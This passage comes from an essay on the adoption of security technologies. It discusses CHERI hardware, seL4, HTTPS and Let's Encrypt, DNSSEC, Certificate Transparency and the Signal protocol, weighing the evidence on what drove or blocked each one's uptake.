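In the earlier example, a function reserves 64 bytes for a user's name, and the return address occupies the next 8 bytes. If the 64 bytes begin at address 4,096, the program's capability for them covers addresses 4,096 to 4,159 and permits reading and writing. When an attacker sends 72 bytes, the first 64 fit in the reserved space, but the next would go to address 4,160. Before storing that byte, the processor checks the address against the capability's limits and raises an exception because it lies outside them. The return address stays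 intact, and the operating system normally shuts the program down.

The attacker cannot get around this by writing a false capability into memory, because an ordinary write clears the tag and the processor will not use an untagged capability. Programs can make new capabilities only from those they already hold, and can narrow the limits but not widen them.

SoftBound made a similar comparison in software, which slowed programs heavily, whereas CHERI's circuits make it as part of each memory access. Limits alone do not stop a program from using memory it has already released, so CHERI systems need extra software to find and disable capabilities that still refer to that memory.

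Capabilities also make compartmentalisation easier, which means dividing a program into parts that can each reach only what they need. A browser could give its image decoder one capability for the compressed picture and another for the finished one. A malicious picture that took over the decoder still could not reach the user's passwords.

### The Morello board

DARPA spent more than $30 million on CHERI, and Arm joined the work in 2014. In 2019 Britain launched Digital Security by Design, a programme with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million from industry. Arm led the largest project, which received £37.5 million to build a demonstrator. Arm promised only that the technology, if successful, "could be implemented in future hardware".

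Arm's engineers added CHERI to an existing processor design that cloud companies use in their servers, producing Morello, an experimental chip and circuit board released in 2022. Watson, Moore and colleagues report in *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* that the chip reached its target speed of 2.5 gigahertz. Within weeks of the first chips arriving, Morello was running a complete Unix-type operating system and a version of WebKit, Apple's browser engine. The researchers also had a machine-checked proof that the processor's specification, about 60,000 lines long, confines malicious code as intended.

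Morello refuted the objection that CHERI could not work in a modern processor, but it was less useful for measuring how much CHERI's protections slow a processor. *Dynamic performance*, on CTSRD-CHERI's own website, explains that the programme allowed only one year for development, so the board's speed differs from what an optimised commercial chip would achieve.

Watson and colleagues cite two estimates of the benefit. Microsoft's security staff estimated that CHERI would have stopped at least 67 per cent of a set of past Microsoft vulnerabilities, and Capabilities Limited put the figure at 74 per cent for open-source desktop software. Both estimates came from reviewing records of past flaws, not from attacking a working chip. Microsoft's figure also assumed that the system would clear new memory and disable most pointers to released memory, and without those additions it was about 31 per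 cent. Capabilities Limited had a stake in the result, since Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021) describes it as a Cambridge spinout with a CHERI researcher among its leaders.

### Why no phone maker ordered the chip

The British programme expected Arm to put CHERI into a standard processor design, and the makers of phone operating systems to then support that design. The programme aimed to break a deadlock like the one that held back IPv6. Chip makers will not build hardware that has no software, programmers will not write software for hardware that does not exist, and customers do not ask for either.

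*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), examined why the deadlock continued. The consultancy RSM UK interviewed representatives of 18 companies, at least six of them not already working on CHERI, and received 22 valid survey responses. The study concluded that the barriers were "largely economic". Developing a processor as complex as a phone's costs hundreds of millions of dollars. CHERI's circuits would compete for chip space with circuits for better cameras, longer battery life and AI features, which customers already want. The interviewees agreed that Apple, Google and Microsoft were unlikely to ask for CHERI, and that Arm had no economic reason to go ahead alone.

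Much of this economic barrier comes from the work of making existing software compatible. The programme's projects found that software needed changes to less than 0.1 per cent of its code, but for 50 million lines of C and C++ that could still mean 50,000 lines. Engineers would have to find and change those lines, then recompile and retest everything, and many app developers would have to do the same. DSIT estimated that the work would take a company such as Google or Apple thousands, if not millions, of hours.

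Arm's customers also had the option of memory tagging, which was easier to adopt and catches most of the same errors, but not with certainty. As with address randomisation, the easier, partial protection spread first.

The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which RSM wrote for UKRI, the public body that funded the programme, concluded that adoption through Arm was "not likely in the medium term". The technology was sound, but updating the software was prohibitively expensive without demand from a major supplier. Arm has announced no commercial CHERI processor, but it told the evaluators that it was still interested, and it is designing its own way of separating parts of a program to be compatible with CHERI's. The industry analyst Harold writes in *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* that Arm "could find no commercial argument for it", though he gives no source.

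### Smaller chips and smaller companies

In 2022 Microsoft introduced another way to adopt CHERI with CHERIoT, a version for microcontrollers, the simple processors inside devices such as sensors and industrial equipment. These devices may run only thousands of lines of code, and a new product has no old code to convert. Microsoft began CHERIoT without money from the British programme, which then paid for test boards based on the design. One of these boards, Sonata, costs about £340, while a Morello board cost around $10,000.

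A few small companies are trying to sell the technology. SCI Semiconductor was founded to make CHERIoT chips, which it calls ICENI. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported in September that the company had more than £2 million in orders. Two months later, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips. Secqai, another British company, also plans a CHERI product.

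Codasip, a European company, licenses processor designs to chip makers. It announced a CHERI processor in 2023 and later licensed one to the chip company EnSilica. It put itself up for sale in July 2025, and in April 2026 it said it would sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on CHERI. The American chip maker Onsemi bought that business in a deal that Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip's low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) called modest. Harold suspects that Codasip decided to concentrate on CHERI because nobody had offered enough for the whole company.

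The CHERI Alliance, a trade association that Codasip founded, surveyed the field in early 2026 with government funding, drawing on news, open data and interviews (Finney, *CHERI Adoption Programme*, 2026). *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (CHERI Alliance, 2026) found that most projects were still evaluations, prototypes or early pilots. Software was improving quickly, but few production chips existed, programming tools were fragmented and commercial demand was limited. The finding of limited demand is more credible because a trade association has an incentive to exaggerate demand.

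### What stated intentions are worth

The most encouraging result in UKRI's evaluation is that 80 per cent of the 14 survey respondents rated Morello positively for possible use in their future products. Only six respondents were businesses, and all six were already taking part in projects the programme funded. The target was for 200 companies to rate the board positively, but fewer than 200 took part in the programme.

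Results like these depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. In DSIT's survey, 11 of the 14 people who answered the question had heard of CHERI, compared with 26 per cent in an earlier survey with 76 responses. Organisations with links to CHERI had publicised both surveys, so even the lower figure is probably too high for industry as a whole.

Respondents can also call CHERI "extremely important" without having to give up anything, such as a camera feature, to make room for it. Those who do are often security specialists with no say over their company's products. DSIT found that technical staff knew about CHERI but that senior decision-makers were much less familiar with it.

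Companies' forecasts about their own products were better informed, but still too optimistic. In their July 2025 report, the evaluators expected Codasip, SCI and Secqai to have commercial products on sale that year or in early 2026. In September 2026, SCI was still raising money to increase production. DSIT had described Codasip's processor as commercially available in 2024, but a year later the evaluators found that nobody could buy it.

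Spending is better evidence than opinion. UKRI counted £238 million of private investment connected with the programme, about twice the target. Nearly £132 million of this was research spending beyond the funded projects, mostly by large companies such as Google and Microsoft. But a large company can afford to research a technology for years just to keep the option open. SCI has only £2 million in orders, but they come from customers who intend to use the chips.

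Unfavourable answers deserve more weight than favourable ones because most interviewees had good reason to be hopeful about CHERI. Of the 25 people interviewed for the final evaluation, 21 had received grants from the programme and only two were outside experts. The evaluation ruled out the route through Arm despite this, which makes that finding more credible. The agreement between the two British studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same consultancy carried out both and drew on many of the same contacts.

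Neither study can show what the programme caused. The evaluators had no comparison group because they thought nobody would have built such hardware without the programme. That is plausible for Morello but less certain for the smaller chips. Microsoft and Codasip developed theirs without the programme's money, although Codasip first became involved with CHERI after receiving a Morello board.

### seL4 and the helicopter

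seL4 is also a safer design with a working demonstration, but it is software, so adopters do not have to wait for a new chip. It is a microkernel, an operating-system core reduced to the few jobs that need full control of the computer, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Everything else, including file systems and most device drivers, runs outside it with fewer privileges.

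In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel's roughly 9,000 lines of C correctly implement its specification. The kernel therefore has no buffer overflows, and no input can make it crash. Later proofs showed that it keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission, and that the compiled machine code matches the C. The proofs assume that the processor works correctly, and they apply only to certain processors and settings. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent building reusable tools.

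From 2012 to 2017, DARPA tested seL4 on vehicles including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, professional hackers could easily take over its computers. Engineers then put seL4 underneath the existing software and confined less trusted parts, including a copy of Linux, to their own compartments. The hackers were given control of one compartment and had six weeks to reach the rest of the system, but they failed. Boeing only had to separate the parts that mattered most for flight, not rewrite all of the helicopter's software.

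seL4 has been free, open software since 2014. Defence and aerospace companies use it, and the Chinese carmaker Nio has built part of its vehicle operating system on it. Older kernels from the same family, without the proof, have run on more than a billion phone modem chips. Companies were evidently willing to use small kernels of this kind, but as components inside a product and not as replacements for Windows or Linux.

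The main obstacle to replacing systems like Linux with seL4 is that seL4 leaves out much of what they provide. Much of Linux consists of drivers for particular devices. A laptop maker that switched to seL4 would have to rewrite the drivers and services it needed, or run the whole of Linux in one compartment. The second option is easy but gives little protection, because the user's browser, email and files would all share that compartment. Laptop programs are harder to separate than a helicopter's camera and flight controls, which exchange little data, because people constantly move things between them. Extending the kernel is also slow, since engineers must update the proof whenever they change the code it covers.

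These reasons follow from the design. They are weaker evidence than interviews with companies that considered seL4 and rejected it, which would show whether the proof affected the decision.

### Research that solves part of the problem

Compartmentalisation has had the same difficulty elsewhere. In *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) compared 211 research works with 61 mainstream systems that divide programs into compartments. They chose the research partly by screening the titles of 9,083 conference papers. Two of the four had worked for SCI Semiconductor, which sells hardware for compartmentalisation.

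They split the task into deciding where to divide a program, giving programmers a way to express the division, and enforcing it while the program runs. Researchers had made progress on all three but had rarely tackled them together. Mainstream developers still mostly divided programs by hand and enforced the division with older, slower mechanisms. For example, researchers have long advised developers to isolate cryptographic keys from the rest of a program, but no leading cryptography library has adopted a practical way of doing it.

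CHERI makes the enforcement faster and seL4 makes it trustworthy, but before a company can ship anything, someone must also decide which parts of an old program should be allowed to communicate. Boeing's engineers had to work that out for the helicopter, and someone would have to do it again for each large program on a phone or laptop.

The table sets both designs against the eight conditions, for the large markets they did not enter.

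| Condition | CHERI in phones | seL4 in general-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Yes, but few customers would pay for it | Yes, but small if Linux stays in one compartment |
| Low safety cost | No | No, because of the rewriting |
| Compatibility | Partial: recompiling and some changes | Poor, except by running an old system inside it |
| Free usable code | Yes | Yes |
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | Yes |
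| Inside champion | Among engineers, but not senior managers | None with enough influence |
| Trigger event | No | No |
| Mandate | No | No |

Free code and a small number of gatekeepers were not enough to get CHERI adopted. DSIT calculated that support from any two of the main mobile operating systems would have opened about 60 per cent of the market to CHERI, but this concentration also meant that a handful of companies could keep it out. DSIT thought that a serious, well-publicised attack on phones or pressure from regulators might change these companies' minds. By 2025, the evaluation's interviewees mentioned government influence more often than any other outside factor. Britain's procurement rules encourage secure technology but do not require CHERI or any other form of memory safety.

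### Whether it is too early to judge

CHERI's supporters can reply that hardware takes decades to spread. Morello appeared only in 2022, and even memory tagging, backed by Arm and Apple, took six years to become a default. DSIT's interviewees expected a technology like CHERI to take five or six years to reach phones, and telecoms companies plan their equipment about as far ahead. The British programme ended in 2025, so its final evaluation could hardly have found widespread use.

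This is a good reason not to call CHERI a failure in microcontrollers, where DSIT expected simple consumer devices to take two or three years and companies have only recently begun to prepare chips for sale. It is less convincing for phones, because the five or six years begin when a company decides to build the product, and no phone maker has announced that decision. CHERI still needs an order from a large customer, sixteen years after the research began.

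Because seL4 runs on ordinary processors, slow hardware cannot explain its absence from laptops and servers either. If the main obstacle is the software around a safer design, the arrival of CHERI chips will not remove it. A better sign of progress would be a company paying to convert a large existing product, as Google did when it repaired control-flow integrity for Android.

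## Web encryption: what happened when cost, effort and defaults changed

CHERI and seL4 each faced several obstacles at once, so we can't tell from their histories what removing just one would have done. The history of web encryption comes closer to answering that question. The early browser maker Netscape introduced HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, in the mid-1990s, but in 2013 only about a quarter of page loads used it. Between 2010 and 2018, outsiders and companies changed the conditions for adoption one after another. A hobbyist's tool made it easy to attack unencrypted connections, a search engine began ranking encrypted sites higher, a nonprofit made encryption free and automatic, and a browser began warning users about sites that lacked it.

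### What a certificate is for

Anyone between a browser and a website, such as the internet provider or another customer on a café's wifi, can read or alter a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS encrypts the connection, but encryption doesn't help if an impostor is at the other end. The website must therefore present a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms that a particular encryption key belongs to, say, example.org. Browser makers decide which authorities to accept, and any accepted authority can issue a certificate for any website.

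The obstacles to web encryption were money and administrative work, rather than the slowdown that held back SoftBound. *Let's Encrypt*, an account by Aas, Barnes and colleagues of the certificate authority they founded, calls the effect of modern encryption on performance negligible in typical uses. Website owners bore the expense and did the work, while visitors got most of the protection. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. They let about a fifth of certificates lapse.

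### Firesheep makes an old attack easy

In October 2010 Eric Butler, a programmer in Seattle, released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. At the time, Facebook, Twitter and many other sites encrypted little more than the login. After login, the site gave the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identified the user, and the browser sent it unencrypted with every later request. Firesheep collected these cookies from open wifi and listed the people nearby by name. Clicking on a name opened that person's account. Specialists had known about the attack for years, but Firesheep let anybody carry it out. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day.

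Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months after Firesheep's release, and Twitter followed two months later. Twitter made it the default in 2012 and Facebook in 2013. Firesheep probably led both companies to act sooner, but they faced other pressures too. Google had already made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, and Facebook was dealing with the mass theft of Tunisian users' passwords when it introduced the option.

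There is no comparable figure for the encrypted share of page loads in 2010, so the effect of Firesheep on the whole web is unknown. It can't have been very large, because only 27 per cent of page loads in Firefox were encrypted in 2013 (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023, *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let’s Encrypt*). Firesheep embarrassed sites where users had accounts to steal, but sites without accounts, such as a recipe site, had no reason to respond.

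### A small reward from Google

In August 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) quotes Google's description of this as "a very lightweight signal". The change gave website owners a private benefit from encryption, since a higher ranking brings visitors.

The encrypted share in Firefox rose from 27 per cent in 2013 to 39 per cent in 2015, but the ranking signal can't account for the whole increase. In June 2013, more than a year before the signal, Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, started giving all its customers free encryption in September 2014. In 2015 the US government ordered its agencies to use HTTPS. No published figures separate sites that cared about their search ranking from sites that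 did not, so the signal's effect is hard to isolate.

### Let's Encrypt removes the price and the work

Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects. In 2012, researchers at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, were designing a way to issue certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla was planning a free certificate authority. The two teams combined their work in 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run Let's Encrypt. Because Mozilla was involved, Let's Encrypt, like Rust, was only partly an outsider's project.

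Let's Encrypt, the new authority, needed existing browsers to accept its certificates. Applying to the browser makers would have taken years to work, because many old phones never receive updates, and buying an established authority's credentials would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt, so nearly every browser accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates immediately. ISRG (2025) acknowledges that it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust.

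Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates through a protocol called ACME, which works as follows when a program on a web server wants a certificate for example.org:

1. The program creates an account key, registers it with Let's Encrypt and requests the certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token.
3. The program puts the token in a file at an agreed address on example.org and reports that it is ready.
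4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. Finding the token there shows that the program controls the site.
5. The program sends the key that the website will use for encryption, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate for it.
6. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

Other ways to prove control of a domain name suit large sites with many servers. Certbot, a free program from EFF, handles the server's side of this exchange and edits the server's settings to turn on HTTPS.

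Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depended on each other. An authority that employs people to check applications can't afford to give away millions of certificates, and a server can't renew a certificate unattended if somebody has to enter a credit card number. In 2018 ISRG spent about $3 million, not counting donated services, or about two cents for each of the 155 million names its certificates covered at the start of 2019.

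StartCom, an earlier certificate authority, gave away certificates for non-commercial use from 2011, but without full automation. Most of the web was still unencrypted four years later, which suggests that free certificates alone were not enough. This is only rough evidence because StartCom charged for cancelling a certificate, which became a problem in 2014, when a serious flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace theirs.

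Automation also let web hosting companies encrypt their customers' sites without asking them to do anything. By 2019, about 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Around half of the domain names Let's Encrypt covered came through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers. Millions of small sites that had lacked HTTPS got it by default because one company decided to provide it.

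Let's Encrypt also limited its certificates to 90 days, partly to push administrators into automating renewal. It will shorten them to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). Renewing a 45-day certificate after two-thirds of its life, as advised, means about twelve renewals a year, which few people would want to do by hand. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) explains that the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires similar reductions from every public authority. Automated renewal is therefore close to mandatory, whichever public authority a site uses.

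### Chrome labels unencrypted sites

Chrome used to show a padlock on encrypted pages and no warning on unencrypted ones. In July 2018 it began to mark every page sent over plain HTTP as "Not secure". If a shop or bank still used HTTP, its customers now saw that warning when they visited its site in Chrome.

In Firefox's data, the encrypted share rose by 21 points in 2017, to 67 per cent at the end of the year, and by 10 points in 2018, the year the label arrived, to 77 per cent at the end of the year. The slower growth does not mean that the label failed, because the sites still using HTTP by 2018 were probably the most neglected or had the most reluctant owners. Owners also had nearly two years to act before the general label appeared, since Google announced its plans in September 2016 and in early 2017 started to warn about pages that asked for passwords or card numbers.

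Chrome has since gone further and now asks every user for permission before opening an unencrypted connection, a change announced in October (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). This had been an optional setting since 2022 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*). Making it the default took four years, even though one company controlled every step.

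### Encryption in 2026

The global share of encrypted page loads in Firefox has stayed at about 80 per cent since around 2020, while in the United States it is close to 95 per cent. ISRG suspects that much of the unencrypted traffic goes to organisations' internal sites, but says little is known about it.

Let's Encrypt now serves more than 750 million websites, according to ISRG figures in Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026). W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let’s Encrypt as SSL certificate authority* puts its share at 60.5 per cent of all websites. Portnoy and Warren (2026) report in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that Certbot alone manages nearly 50 million names.

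The number of certificates Let's Encrypt issues is a poorer guide to its influence. Its *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse* (2026) reports six to ten million a day, but most of these must be renewals, and halving the lifetime of certificates will roughly double the number without protecting any more sites.

### Which effects can be separated

| Change | Condition it altered | Encrypted page loads in Firefox, before | After |
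|---|---|---|---|
| Firesheep, October 2010 | Trigger event | No comparable figure | 27% (2013) |
| Google's ranking signal, August 2014 | Private benefit | 27% (2013) | 39% (2015) |
| Let's Encrypt, December 2015 | Safety cost | 39% (2015) | 67% (end of 2017) |
| Chrome's label for all HTTP pages, July 2018 | Mandate, in a mild form | 67% (end of 2017) | 77% (end of 2018) |

Figures for HTTPS use are comparable only if they come from the same browser and method. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who both visit Google, which uses HTTPS, and then the same nine unencrypted search results. One opens each result in a new tab, so only one of ten page loads is encrypted. The other goes back to Google between results, so about half are encrypted.

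Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015, so it can't have caused the earlier rise from 27 to 39 per cent. Supporters who measure its success from 2013, when its founders created the nonprofit, count those 12 percentage points as part of it.

Let's Encrypt mattered most for small sites, while large companies mostly used other certificate authorities. Until July 2019, none of the hundred most popular sites used its certificates. Yet among the 100 top sites on Google's list, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 per cent in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute this growth to public demand and to new browser features that worked only on encrypted sites. They credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace for the growth among less popular sites, where the share with HTTPS available rose from 30 to 40 per cent in ten months.

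*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) found that most page visits were encrypted because of a minority of popular sites. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt's certificates secured only 3.7 per cent of the encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. If about 80 per cent of all traffic was encrypted, that is roughly 3 per cent of the total, whereas the encrypted share had risen by about 41 percentage points since 2015.

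This calculation understates Let's Encrypt's contribution. A single page from a large news site may open dozens of connections to advertisers and other companies, which makes small sites look less important than they are. Free certificates also put pressure on other certificate authorities and made it reasonable for browsers to warn about HTTP. Google would have struggled to justify warnings on a small football club's site if the club had to pay $178 a year to avoid them. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) claims a "leading role" for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit, which seems fair for the number of sites and somewhat generous for the number of page loads.

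The effects of free certificates, restricted browser features and warnings overlapped too much between 2016 and 2018 for anyone to separate their contributions to the growth of encryption. Each change also reached the whole world at about the same time, so there was no control group. Yet in February 2017 the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome on Windows was 63 per cent in the United States, 36 per cent in Japan and 29 per cent in South Korea. All three countries had the same free certificates and browser, so local conditions must have mattered a great deal, but Felt and colleagues could not say which ones.

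### DNSSEC: paying people to sign

DNSSEC is a useful contrast because a subsidy changed only one side of it. An attacker who forges an answer from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, can send visitors to a different server. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name signs its records, and the resolver, a computer that looks up names for users, can check the signature. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky publicised a flaw that made forging answers much easier, and the US government ordered its agencies to sign their names. Engineers signed the top level of DNS in 2010.

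Ozment and Schechter had hoped that subsidies would help get DNSSEC adopted. The Swedish and Dutch registries, which manage names ending in .se and .nl, tried this by giving registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, a discount for each signed name. The discount was small, but a registrar that automated signing could collect it on hundreds of thousands of names. The Dutch discount began in 2012, and within about a year registrars had signed more than a million .nl names. By 2017 about half of .se names and about half of .nl names were signed, compared with about 1 per cent of .com names.

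Taejoong Chung and colleagues studied registrars that year and found that some signed most of their customers' .se or .nl names but hardly any of their .com names. This is unusually good evidence that the discount caused the signing, because each registrar used the same staff and software for all of these names.

In another 2017 study, Chung and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the resolvers they examined requested signatures, but only 12 per cent of those checked them. More recent measurements suggest that about a third of internet users have a resolver that checks them.

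If a bank signs its DNS records and an attacker sends a customer's resolver a false address, the resolver will reject the address only if it checks signatures. Signing therefore doesn't protect customers whose resolvers don't check. It also creates a new risk for the bank, because a mistake with its signatures can make its website unreachable for every customer whose resolver does check. Registrars received the discount for signing, but no one paid internet providers to check signatures.

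HTTPS removes much of the remaining benefit. If a forged answer sends a customer to the wrong server, that server can't normally present a valid certificate for the bank, and the browser shows a warning. Certificate authorities are the main exception, because an attacker who can feed forged answers to an authority's resolver may be able to obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Industry rules have therefore required authorities to check DNSSEC signatures since March 2026. One such check can protect all of a site's visitors, whatever resolvers they use.

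DNSSEC also supported DANE, a 2012 standard that was a direct rival to Let's Encrypt. DANE let a website publish its own key in signed records, so the site would not have needed a certificate authority. But browsers had no reason to support DANE until websites used it, and websites gained nothing from it until browsers supported it. In 2019, Aas and colleagues found almost no websites using DANE and no major browser supporting it. Let's Encrypt avoided this deadlock by issuing ordinary certificates, which worked for the first site that installed one and so, in the threshold model, required no other adopters.

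### Two responses to certificate fraud

Let's Encrypt made certificates easier to get, but did little about dishonest or careless certificate authorities. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to impersonate Google to about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already proposed a defence in 2008. Their system, Perspectives, used computers around the world, called notaries, to contact websites regularly and record their keys. A browser could check the key it received against those recorded by several notaries. An attacker on a café's wifi might send the browser a false key, but could not easily send the same key to notaries on other continents. In 2011 the independent researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, which developed this idea into a replacement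 for certificate authorities. Users would choose which notaries to trust, and could drop one that misbehaved. Both systems were available as free Firefox add-ons, but no major browser built either in.

Google's engineers published the specification for Certificate Transparency in 2013. A certificate authority must send each new certificate to public logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed promise to list the certificate, and the authority attaches these promises to it. The browser rejects certificates without them. Anyone can search the logs, so Google or a bank can look for certificates it never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it is very hard to use one secretly. Chrome required the system for all certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple followed later that year.

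The table compares these designs with HTTPS and DNSSEC.

| Condition | HTTPS from 2015 | DNSSEC | Perspectives and Convergence | Certificate Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Small, then larger as browsers added rewards and warnings | Very small, apart from discounts | Yes, for users who installed them | Yes, for site owners who watch the logs |
| Low safety cost | Yes | No, because mistakes cause outages | No, because of extra queries | Yes for browsers, moderate for authorities |
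| Compatibility | Yes | Partial | Poor on some networks | Yes |
| Free usable code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inside champion | Yes, at Mozilla and Google | At some registries | No | Yes, at Google |
| Trigger event | Firesheep and Snowden | Kaminsky's flaw | DigiNotar | DigiNotar |
| Mandate | Partly, through browsers | Only for some governments' sites | No | Yes, from Chrome |

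### Design or position

Certificate Transparency came from Google, which makes Chrome, while the notary systems came from outside. But the reasons Google engineer Adam Langley gave in September 2011 for not adopting Convergence in Chrome were technical. Almost no users change their browser's settings, so nearly everyone would rely on whichever notaries Google chose, and Google would probably have to run them. If those notaries failed, secure browsing would stop working for Chrome's users. Notaries also can't reach a company's internal sites, and a browser can't reach the notaries from a hotel's wifi until the guest has logged in.

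Langley later helped design Certificate Transparency, so he was not a neutral judge. But his objections follow from how the notary systems work and would have applied equally to a proposal from Google. Certificate Transparency avoids them because the promise arrives with the certificate, so the browser does not have to contact anyone else while the user waits.

Comparing two projects by the same outsider helps separate the quality of a design from the position of the person proposing it. In 2011, Peter Eckersley of EFF proposed Sovereign Keys, another new way of proving a website's identity. It required changes to browsers and was not adopted. He then helped found Let's Encrypt, which succeeded without requiring browser changes. As with Crispin Cowan's StackGuard and PointGuard, the successful design was the one that fitted existing software.

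Google also failed with a design of its own. Its engineers helped to write HPKP, a standard that let a website tell browsers to accept only particular keys, but Google's support could not make up for the danger the design posed to sites that adopted it. A site that lost its keys could lock out its own visitors, and an attacker who briefly took over a site could lock them out on purpose. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) examined HPKP among other responses to attacks on certificate authorities. In February 2017 Felt and colleagues found that only 0.5 per cent of about a million sites used HPKP, and Chrome removed it two years later.

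Google was able to make Certificate Transparency compulsory because it controlled Chrome. Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their own mistakes, and a university could not have made them do it. Google could, because few websites would buy certificates that don't work in Chrome. It still uses this power. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that depends on one widely used type of authority key. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that haven't done so.

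Certificate authorities eventually adopted the idea behind Perspectives. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was testing a system that checks who controls a website from several networks at once, so that an attacker who diverts traffic on one of them can't obtain a false certificate. It adopted the system the following year, and the CA/Browser Forum has since made similar checks compulsory for every public certificate authority. The checks happen when an authority issues a certificate, so they don't delay the user or fail on hotel wifi. Browser makers had refused to build notaries into their browsers, but they were willing to require much the same check from the authorities.

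## The Signal protocol and contact tracing: case reports of fast adoption

Moxie Marlinspike never got Convergence into a browser, but his next project, the Signal protocol, reached more than a billion people. He developed it with the cryptographer Trevor Perrin, and WhatsApp built it into its messaging app between 2014 and 2016. In April 2020 a group of academics published a private way to trace people's contacts during the pandemic, and about a week later Apple and Google announced a very similar system. Much of the evidence about how these companies decided comes from people who took part in the decisions.

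The Signal protocol provides end-to-end encryption, which means only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. HTTPS protects a message on its way to the company's server, but the company can read it there. With end-to-end encryption, the server passes on text it cannot decrypt, so neither an intruder nor a court can get readable messages from it.

### Three messages between Alice and Bob

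An attacker can still steal keys from a phone. If Alice used the same key for years, an attacker who copied it could read everything she had ever sent or would send. The protocol's double ratchet avoids this by constantly replacing keys (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025, *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*).

The Signal protocol combines two techniques. The first is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For each message, the phone puts its current chain key through this function to get a message key and the next chain key, then deletes the old ones. The second is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Alice combines her private key with Bob's public key, Bob combines his private key with Alice's public key, and both get the same secret number. An eavesdropper who sees only the public keys can't calculate it.

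A short conversation works like this:

1. Alice sends a message. Her phone derives its key from a secret that the two phones already share, then deletes the key. The message carries her current public key.
2. Bob replies. His phone creates a new pair of keys and combines the private one with Alice's public key to derive the key for his reply. The reply carries his new public key.
3. Alice answers. Her phone also creates a new pair, combines the private key with Bob's new public key, and derives the key for her answer.

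Suppose a thief records the conversation and copies every key on Alice's phone just after she sends the first message. The thief can't read that message, because the phone has deleted its key and nobody can run the function backwards. The thief can read Bob's reply, because the stolen keys include the private key needed to decrypt it. But Alice's answer depends on a private key that her phone created after the theft, so the thief can no longer read the conversation.

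This protection works only against a thief who listens passively. Perrin and colleagues warn that someone with stolen keys could also impersonate Alice, or intercept the conversation and substitute other keys. A thief who has the unlocked phone can read the messages saved on it.

A large quantum computer could break the Diffie-Hellman step, so an attacker could record messages now and decrypt them later. In 2025 Signal therefore added a second ratchet that uses a post-quantum algorithm. Schneier on Security's *Signal’s Post-Quantum Cryptographic Implementation* explains that the app mixes a key from each ratchet, so an attacker has to break both. Because post-quantum keys are far larger than the older kind, Signal doesn't exchange a complete new one with every message, which means the new ratchet takes more messages to recover from a theft.

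### How the protocol got into WhatsApp

Marlinspike and the roboticist Stuart Anderson founded a security company in 2010 and released TextSecure, an encrypted texting app. Twitter bought the company a year later, and the app became open source. In 2013 Marlinspike left Twitter and founded Open Whisper Systems to continue the work. According to Increment's *Story of Signal*, the project was funded by grants and had fewer than ten full-time and part-time members.

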